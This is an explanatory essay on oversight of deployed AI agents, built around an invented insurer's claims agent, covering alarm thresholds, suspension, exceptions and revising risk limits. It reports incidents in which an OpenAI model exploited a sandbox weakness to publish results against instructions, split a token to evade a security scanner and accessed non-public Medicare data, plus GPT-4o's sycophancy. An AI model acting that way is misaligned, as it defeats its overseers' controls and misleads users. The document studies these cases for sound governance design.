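Suppose the invented insurer's weekly audit finds three wrong payments and nobody has agreed what to do next. The auditors want to stop the agent, the head of claims wants another week of data, and the agent keeps paying claims while they argue. If its error rate has doubled to 2%, each day of delay costs an extra €2,000. The insurer can avoid most of this delay by writing down in advance, for each alarm, the first action, who has the authority to order it, the deadline, and what happens if that person does nothing.

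### Five steps from a closer look to re-approval

The response should start small because many alarms are false. An alarm set at three wrong payments in 125 files goes off about once every eight weeks even if the agent is healthy. If the insurer suspended the agent for three days each time, a healthy agent would be idle for about 20 working days a year.

Shutting an agent down suddenly can also do harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent stopped halfway through its work, leaving the bank with unhedged positions. Their framework has four levels of containment. The mildest adds monitoring and human checkpoints for high-risk decisions. The next lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans. The third withdraws some tools or makes them read-only, and the last moves the agent into a simulated environment where its actions have no outside effect. They reserve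 termination for critical violations that these levels can't contain.

The invented insurer uses five steps. Its chief risk officer oversees risk for the whole company and doesn't report to the head of claims.

| Step at the invented insurer | When it applies | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at a sample | An alarm goes off | Lead auditor | 2 working days | The chief risk officer takes over and step 2 begins |
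| 2. Require approval for certain actions | The sample confirms a problem in one kind of claim | Head of claims | 1 working day | Software holds the largest payments of that kind for approval |
| 3. Withdraw permissions | Step 2 hasn't worked after a week, or the agent has exceeded its authority | Head of claims, or software if the agent has exceeded its authority | Same day | Software withdraws the permission |
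| 4. Suspend | Narrower measures can't contain the loss or harm | Head of claims or chief risk officer, either alone | 2 hours | Software stops all payments |
| 5. Re-approve | Staff have found the cause and the agent has passed its tests | Chief risk officer | 10 working days from suspension | The agent stays suspended and the board's risk committee decides what replaces it |

In *Recursive Governance*, a missed review deadline leads directly to quarantine. At the hypothetical insurer, quarantine would send 500 claims a day to a team that had been too busy to read a small sample. So when a deadline is missed, the insurer first passes the decision to someone else and restricts one kind of payment.

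### The claims agent's response table

The response to an alarm doesn't have to start at step 1. The table assumes the narrower version of the invented agent, which may pay claims or refer them to staff but may not refuse any.

| Kind of change | Trigger | First response | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk exposure | Auditors find 3 or more wrong payments in a week's 125 files | Step 1: read 20 more claims that resemble the wrong ones | Lead auditor | 2 working days | The chief risk officer takes over, and the largest payments on such claims wait for approval |
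| Compliance | The agent closes 1 claim without a payment or a staff decision | Step 3: remove its ability to close unpaid claims | Software, then head of claims | Immediately, with a review by the next working day | The restriction stays |
| Stakeholder impact | More than 5% of a month's postal customers wait over two weeks | Step 2: staff approve any further request for documents | Head of customer service | 2 working days | Software blocks further requests and sends the claims to staff |
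| Reviewer workload | Staff have more than 60 files a day, averaged over a week (75% of capacity) | Borrow a reviewer from another team | Head of claims | 5 working days | Software gives the agent fewer new claims until the average returns to 60 |

With the exposure trigger, the insurer takes 2.2 weeks on average to detect an error rate of 2%. The sample adds two days and the decision adds one, for a total of 2.8 weeks. The extra loss over that time is about €28,000, which is within the €40,000 that the insurer will bear for one episode.

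The 20 extra files should resemble the wrong payments, for example by involving the same repair shop or type of damage. A random sample of 20 would be weak evidence, because it would contain no wrong payments two times out of three even if the agent had a 2% error rate. Reading the 20 files over two days also keeps the week's average workload at 59 files a day, just below the workload trigger.

Step 2 can easily overwhelm the same team. Suppose the wrong payments are all for roof damage. The agent decides about 42 roof claims a day on its own, so requiring approval for all of them would raise the team's workload to 97 files a day, when it can handle only 80. Requiring approval for only the largest tenth would add about four. If the insurer wants wider checks, it has to arrange extra reviewers in advance.

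The compliance response requires little extra work because the agent never had authority to refuse claims. If it had started refusing 20 a month, staff would receive about one more file a day. The stakeholder trigger uses waiting times because the claims system can measure all of them, whereas wrongful decisions are discovered only through audits or complaints.

The workload row needs a different kind of response because most of the other steps give staff more files to read. Cutting the agent's intake makes some customers wait, but the queue is visible and staff can still read each file properly. Nobody may reduce the audit sample to save time, because the exposure trigger depends on it.

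The insurer should also check its table for readings that trigger no response. Wang and colleagues give an example matrix for investment banks in which the bank increases monitoring of a trading agent when it deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricts it when it uses an unauthorised instrument, and isolates it when a position exceeds 150% of the limit. A position at 120% of the limit would trigger none of these responses if it fitted the agent's usual strategy.

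### Automatic and human stops

Software can safely act without asking anyone if the signal is clear and the action is easy to undo. The first unauthorised refusal meets both conditions, but three wrong payments in a week do not, because a person has to find out whether they share a cause.

An organisation should test an automatic response separately from the alarm that triggers it. In a synthetic evaluation, Wang and colleagues' framework detected 99.8% of violations but stopped only 58% of attempted violations before completion. Synthetic figures are a poor guide to rates in real use, but these show how large the gap between detection and prevention can be.

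A stop also has to cover work already under way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The equivalent for the invented insurer would be to hold payments that the agent has approved but the bank hasn't yet sent. If the insurer switched off only the agent, those payments would still go out that evening.

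### The cost of a suspension

A three-day suspension leaves 1,260 of the invented insurer's claims waiting, because staff can decide only 80 of the 500 claims that arrive each day. If the alarm was false, the insurer gains nothing from the delay.

Even a justified suspension can do more harm than good. If the agent's error rate is 2%, a three-day stop avoids €6,000 in extra wrong payments, or less than €5 for each delayed claim. Many customers would rather be paid on time. If a fault makes the agent pay every claim twice, a stop saves €188,000 on the first day, or about €450 for each delayed claim. The insurer should try narrower measures in the first case and suspend the agent at once in the second.

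Wang and colleagues write that wrongly halting legitimate work is "often a more costly error" than missing an occasional violation. That seems reasonable when the missed violation is a €400 payment that the insurer may recover, but much less convincing when it would disclose a medical report or leave a household without heating.

Staff should decide the most urgent claims first, such as those from people who can't heat or lock their homes, rather than simply work through the queue in order of arrival. They can make part payments where the insurer clearly owes something. Customers also need to know that their claims are waiting, or many will ring the same staff to ask.

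Restarting the agent creates another risk, because the repaired agent could pay the whole backlog in a few hours. If the insurer caps payments at €300,000 a day, the agent can make about 750 average payments a day, of which normal work takes 470. The other 280 a day would clear the backlog in four to five working days. This is slower than necessary if the repair worked, but it limits the damage if the repair failed.

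### Agents that depend on the suspended one

Other agents may use a suspended agent's output. *Recursive Governance* proposes mapping an organisation's agents as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those that use its results. When an agent fails its tests, software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. In the simulation with 17 agents, the failure of a trading agent blocked six others, four of them two or more links away. One of the six was an agent that sends alerts when limits are breached. The rule would have switched off this safety control even though it also drew on a healthy source.

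*Recursive Governance* presents this as a guarantee of containment because the rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of the failure. The guarantee holds only if the graph is complete, and it doesn't cover results that other agents used before the alarm. If the invented insurer takes nearly three weeks to find and confirm a problem, blocking those agents stops further errors from spreading but doesn't correct the earlier ones.

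Suppose the invented insurer has a second agent that forecasts the cost of claims. During a suspension, payments fall from €188,000 a day to about €32,000, so the forecasting agent might predict an unusually cheap quarter. A third agent, which acknowledges new claims, might keep promising decisions within minutes. The blocking rule would stop the forecasting agent but not the third agent, because the third agent sends work to the claims agent and doesn't use its results.

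The insurer should therefore decide in advance what each connected agent does during a suspension. The forecasting agent could use last month's figures, and the acknowledgement agent could switch to a different letter. Wang and colleagues add that any subagents to which a restricted agent has delegated work should lose the same permissions. Otherwise, the restricted agent could continue the forbidden work through them.

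### Who may raise a limit or grant an exception

Suppose audits put the hypothetical agent's error rate at 2%, and the head of claims responds by raising the limit from 1.5% to 2.5%. The reports no longer show a breach, but the agent is still losing €80,000 a month. A suspension would immediately hurt the head of claims through missed targets and a growing queue, while much of the harm from continuing would fall on other people. The head of claims would also already know how high to set the new limit to clear the breach. The business owner alone therefore shouldn't be able to raise a limit during a breach.

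Organisations have good reason to leave other decisions to the people closest to the work. A claims handler may recognise that three wrong payments all went to one repair shop and block that shop within an hour. An executive would need a briefing first, and might suspend the whole agent. Sending every decision upwards also lets losses continue while staff wait for an answer.

An organisation can meet both concerns by requiring less approval to tighten controls than to loosen them. At the invented insurer, any claims handler may stop payments until the end of the working day, and the head of claims may suspend the agent without asking permission. To loosen a limit, the head of claims must make a request and the chief risk officer must agree. *Recursive Governance* has a similar rule for the score that represents how much harm an agent could do. The business owner assigns the score, and the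 chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

An exception lets an agent keep working past a limit for a short time without changing the limit. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a summary of the US guidance of April 2026, explains that banks may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent and they have compensating controls. That guidance excludes AI agents, but the principle could apply to them. EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily, for a particular trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

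At the invented insurer, the chief risk officer may grant an exception of up to five working days, and only the board's risk committee may renew it. Nobody at the insurer can waive a legal requirement. The record of each exception lists the limit, the latest reading, the reason, the expected harm, the extra controls and the expiry time. Software automatically restores the limit when the exception expires.

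Suppose a storm doubles the number of claims to 1,000 a day while the agent's error rate is 2%. Suspending the agent would leave more than 900 claims a day waiting. Letting it continue for five days would cost an extra €20,000. If the problem has already cost €28,000, the total would be €48,000, which exceeds the €40,000 tolerance. A three-day exception would just stay within it. The record should therefore show both the loss since the problem began and the expected loss during the exception.

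### Returning a suspended agent to work

Before the agent in the invented example returns to work, it has to make no more than 22 wrong payments on the 1,500 stored claims. It also has to handle recent claims of the kind that caused the suspension, since the stored ones won't contain a repair shop's new invoice wording. The insurer can let the suspended agent decide copies of new claims without paying them, then compare its decisions with the staff's.

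*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a similar process. After several incidents, OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model it had built to work alone for long periods. In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

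In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later, stating that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Neither case shows drift, because the model was new and its pre-release tests had missed this behaviour.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited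 internal access with monitoring, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

OpenAI did not disclose when the pause began or ended, how many incidents there were, what result the replay had to achieve, or who made the decisions. Because the required result is undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before or after seeing the replay's results. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to one command that tried to end every process the model had permission to end in its computing environment. The command timed out, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that affected the rating. The replay was also an imperfect test, because the model might not misbehave the same way twice.

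After the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false and the model may continue. The user understands the task but also wants it finished, so for a serious alarm, a second person should have to agree before the model continues.

### Telling the people affected

The planned response also has to cover when the organisation tells outsiders. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model was researching government spending on medicines, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI learned of the access in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. This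 was a single overreach, and nobody has shown that drift caused it. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company later reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

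Part of the delay came after OpenAI sent its email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agency's security team first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. A notification rule therefore needs to name a recipient and require confirmation that they have read the message.

Statutory deadlines may not apply to the invented insurer's agent, so the insurer sets its own. It tells affected customers within two working days of confirming a problem, even if it doesn't yet know how much it owes them. The head of customer service sends the notice, and if that person misses the deadline, the chief risk officer sends it the next day.

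## Why limits set in advance fail and how to revise them

The hypothetical insurer's response table works only if its indicators measure the behaviour that goes wrong and its managers keep to the limits when a breach becomes expensive. Either condition can fail even when everyone is competent and honest.

### Behaviour that no indicator measures

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that had the unintended side effect of making GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

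OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried it by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It therefore had to weigh good results against a vague objection, and it released the model because the trial users had responded well.

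The user trial was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judged the trial by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in such a trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that this training signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

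OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had that version, but a firm that rents its model may have no earlier version to restore.

OpenAI then changed its release rule so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates.

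The new tests may catch sycophancy, but they won't catch the next behaviour nobody has thought to measure. Expert judgement might catch it, but OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy or how many would have to object to stop a release. If a single objection were always enough, the company would release very little, but if managers could overrule objections freely, they could repeat the mistake of April 2025. The invented insurer could require a procedure instead of a number. Whenever an auditor recorded a concern about a new version, the head of claims would have to answer it in writing before the release. If the auditor still objected, the chief risk officer would decide whether to go ahead. This procedure would still miss changes too small to notice in individual files.

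### Data that nobody has

Sometimes an organisation knows what it should measure but has no data. Rao and colleagues found examples in three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or corrective action. Such thresholds depend on baselines, and their report lists both thresholds and baselines among the field's gaps. One participant found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly.

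Another common problem was the lack of ground truth, meaning reliably correct answers to compare with a system's output. After a system goes into service, these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Without them, an organisation can detect that outputs have changed but not whether they have got worse, and it can't calibrate violation scores of the kind that Kaptein and colleagues propose.

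Participants also asked how to recognise a stale model and how an organisation's quick response to findings affects drift monitoring. Quick corrections protect customers but interrupt the record of drift. If the hypothetical insurer adjusts its agent after every alarm, a year of audits covers a series of slightly different agents, and nobody can tell how far any of them would have drifted without the adjustments.

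The workshops show what practitioners find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is. Rao and colleagues worked from notes rather than recordings. They give the total attendance as over 250, although the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it can't show whether newer tools have helped.

An organisation can create some ground truth by having people decide a few cases carefully. Suppose the invented insurer gives 200 audited files to two senior claims handlers, who work separately and disagree about 10 of them. That is 5% of the files, more than three times the insurer's 1.5% limit on wrong payments, so an audit could find 1.3% or 1.7% depending on who read the files. The handlers can discuss the 10 cases and write rules for similar ones, which should make later audits more consistent. But the exercise takes 400 readings, or five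 days of the whole team's capacity, and it won't reveal mistakes the handlers make because they misunderstand the policy in the same way.

If the insurer had no baseline, it could start with a low payment cap and a provisional limit, then raise the cap once it had audited enough files. But errors on small claims may not predict errors on large ones well.

### Getting used to deviations

An organisation can also have the right measurement and gradually stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. The designers had expected no damage to these rings, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after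 several later ones.

Vaughan describes a sequence that NASA and its contractor repeated. When a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged a higher risk, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. After each safe return, they came to expect the damage and no longer counted similar damage as a deviation. Vaughan argues that these people were mostly following the rules, so inspectors looking for misconduct would have found little. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the contractor's engineers objected to the cold weather, but they lacked the data that was required as proof in NASA's culture.

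The same could happen at the invented insurer. Suppose an audit finds an error rate of 1.6%, just over the limit. Staff investigate, blame a storm and formally accept the result. The next audit finds 1.7%, which now seems close to a rate they have already accepted. A moving baseline would produce the same effect automatically.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why work tends to move towards danger even if nobody decides to take more risk. He pictured everyday work inside three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counteract them only for as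 long as the campaigns continue.

Rasmussen added that several layers of protection can hide this movement, because breaching one layer usually has no visible effect. At the hypothetical insurer, auditors might stop checking original invoices because the payment cap prevents the worst losses, and the payments team might raise the cap because it believes auditors check every invoice. Each decision looks reasonable given what that team believes about the other, and no loss occurs until an expensive forged invoice arrives.

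Rasmussen recommended making the boundaries visible and letting people practise working near them. He was sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because people under pressure may use it up. For the insurer, this means showing staff the original limit beside each new reading. Once a year, someone who took no part in the earlier decisions should also read all the accepted breaches together.

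That reviewer may not know enough to tell a harmless deviation from a dangerous one. Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts are a good reason to review accepted deviations together, but neither establishes how many are too many. Vaughan examined one organisation in depth after a disaster, when the important signals were easier to recognise, and Rasmussen's model doesn't measure how far work is from the boundary.

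### When a measure becomes a target

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge. According to this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Suppose the invented insurer pays its claims team, including its auditors, a bonus if they find no more than 60 wrong payments a year in 6,000 audited files. The auditors then have a reason to call doubtful payments correct. If they call a third of the wrong payments correct, a true error rate of 1.5% looks like the approved 1%, and the agent can reach its limit without any change in the figures. An agent trained or instructed to improve a measure may likewise improve it without achieving what the measure stands for.

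Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are plentiful. The insurer's claims system records processing times automatically, but finding a wrongful refusal takes a person half an hour. A manager who needs a figure for every monthly report will probably choose processing time, and the agent's overseers may come to think speed is what matters.

The simplest remedy is to keep bonuses separate from the indicators that set off alarms. The insurer can also have auditors from another department recheck 50 files each quarter without telling the claims team which ones. Neither measure removes the pressure entirely, because good figures help a manager's career even without a bonus. The recheck is also too small to measure the error rate, since at a true rate of 1.5%, a sample of 50 files would contain no wrong payments almost half the time. The recheck is better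 suited to checking whether the original auditors described the files honestly.

### Limits that loosen when they become costly

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, such as help with making biological weapons. It sets limits on what a model can do, rather than on how a deployed agent's behaviour changes, but it is a well-documented case of an organisation revising its limits. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached specified capabilities, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide them in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause.

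Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly as a response to competition. Its reasoning is that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

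Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds hard to apply. It writes that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company adds that governments have acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

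Some conditional commitments remain. Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. A later update clarifies that the company may pause in other circumstances but doesn't require it to (Anthropic, 2026).

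The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily get the impression that it was binding. The earlier versions support both sides. They included a commitment to pause, but a footnote in the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

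Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't have honoured. Even thezvi accepts that announcing the change in advance was better than breaking the commitment later. These critics therefore object less to the decision to revise than to how firmly Anthropic had presented the earlier limits.

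Anthropic made smaller revisions first. In 2024, after completing a set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders the security standard had to protect against, arguing that the risks in question didn't require protection against the excluded insiders. Both reasons are plausible, but so were those Vaughan found at NASA. An outsider can't tell from the reasons alone whether a limit was badly designed or had merely become inconvenient.

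Requiring approval from someone whom a stricter limit wouldn't hurt helps with this problem, but it can be hard to find such a person with enough authority. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. So the people who propose and approve a looser limit run the company that would fall behind during a pause. The invented insurer has a milder version of the same problem, because its risk committee also answers to shareholders who want the agent to save money.

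### Fixed numbers or judgement with regular review

The best argument for fixed numerical limits is that people who want to continue after a breach have to justify it, whereas before the GPT-4o release uneasy testers had to justify stopping. A fixed limit also stays the same when people get used to bad readings, and outsiders can check whether the organisation kept to it. Anthropic's experience supports this view, even though the company abandoned part of its system. Anthropic reports that its requirements spurred it to build better software for blocking dangerous content, and it has tried to keep some of that pressure by publishing goals and grading its own progress. thezvi doubts that goals will work as well without an obligation to stop.

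The first argument for judgement is that a numerical limit covers only what someone foresaw and can measure. No such limit would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because no release test measured it. A fixed rule can also make information less reliable. Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so would require a very expensive safeguard or a pause. People who review the evidence regularly can take account of new facts, and they don't have to treat an ambiguous test result as clear.

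Whether a fixed number is suitable depends largely on how well the organisation can measure the risk and how much it would lose from a breach. Anthropic was trying to measure a rare catastrophe with immature tests, and a breach could have made it lose its position in the market. The hypothetical insurer audits 6,000 files a year, and its first response to an alarm is to read 20 more. It can therefore reasonably use fixed numbers for wrong payments, waiting times and workload, but it needs judgement for questions such as whether the agent's letters pressure people to accept too little.

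Even when the insurer uses a numerical limit, it still needs judgement to find the cause and choose the repair. Exceeding the limit should only require a named person to act by a certain date. This is easier to sustain if the first consequence is mild, because staff then have less reason to hide a bad reading.

### A procedure for revising limits

Some limits will turn out to be wrong and need to change. Suppose the invented insurer's head of claims wants to raise the threshold for the weekly audit alarm from three wrong payments to four. A healthy agent would then trigger about two false alarms a year instead of seven, and auditors would welcome the time saved.

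The insurer should begin by replaying past incidents to see what the new alarm would have done. Its records may not show this, because staff fixed the agent after the old alarm went off. If an alarm at three went off in the second week of an incident and staff fixed the agent in the third, nobody knows when an alarm at four would have gone off, so the insurer has to estimate it. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the alarm at four would take about 4.1 weeks on average to go off, compared with 2.2 for the alarm at three. With three working days to confirm the problem and decide, the average extra loss would rise from €28,000 to €47,000. Although the false alarms are a nuisance, the proposal fails because this loss exceeds the €40,000 the insurer will bear.

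An insurer with few incidents of its own can use published ones to test its indicators. For example, it could ask which indicators would change if its agent became as sycophantic as GPT-4o. If none would, it needs to add an indicator rather than change the limit on an existing one.

A new limit should then have a trial period in which it isn't enforced and the old limits still apply. Suppose the insurer wants an alarm for when the agent too often asks customers for documents they have already sent. It proposes a limit of 50 such requests a week and records the count for eight weeks. The count stays between 25 and 40, except for one week after a storm, when it reaches 58. Staff read that week's cases and find that customers had sent photographs in several batches and the system had registered only the first. The insurer should correct the system, even though raising the limit to 60 would be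 quicker, because a higher limit would treat repeat requests like these as normal. If the trial reveals serious harm, staff should act on it even though the new limit isn't yet in force.

An eight-week trial is much less informative about rare alarms. With a healthy agent, an audit alarm set at four would have a nearly 75% chance of never going off during the trial, so the insurer would learn little about how often it gives false alarms.

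Next, the insurer should rehearse a breach. The chief risk officer tells the lead auditor to treat the week's count as three wrong payments, and times every step until the head of claims has made a decision. Technicians test the automatic restrictions on a copy of the payment system. The drill may reveal that the alarm goes to someone on leave, just as OpenAI's warning to the Australian government went unread for almost 36 hours. If confirming the problem and deciding takes ten working days instead of three, the average extra loss from a doubled error rate rises from €28,000 to €42,000, and the insurer no longer meets its own condition. A drill is a weaker test of whether managers would suspend the agent, because no customers are waiting and no targets are at risk.

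Each limit also needs a review date. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to monitor or re-evaluate a system, and Anthropic's three-month interval shows that short intervals can reduce quality. The insurer could review alarm levels every six months and limits once a year, with an earlier review after a new model, a change in the law or a confirmed breach. The insurer should not loosen a limit while the agent is exceeding it. If staff miss a review date, the existing limit stays in force.

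Finally, the insurer records every proposal, including those it refuses, since the same request may return when the people who refused it have left.

| Entry in the change record | Invented insurer's example |
|---|---|
| Alarm level | Wrong payments in a week's 125 audited files |
| Original, current and proposed values | 3, 3 and 4 |
| Latest reading | 2 |
| Who proposed the change | Head of claims |
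| Reason given | Auditors lose time to about seven false alarms a year |
| Result of the replay | Average extra loss rises from €28,000 to €47,000 |
| Objections | Lead auditor prefers to keep the earlier warning |
| Who decided, and how | Chief risk officer refused |
| Next review | In six months, or when the model changes |

Anthropic publishes a similar log and keeps earlier versions of its policy online, so critics can trace its revisions. But the people who make a change also write the official reason for it, so the record should include objections in the objectors' own words. It should also keep each limit's original value beside every later one, because a series of small increases can hide drift, as a moving baseline can.
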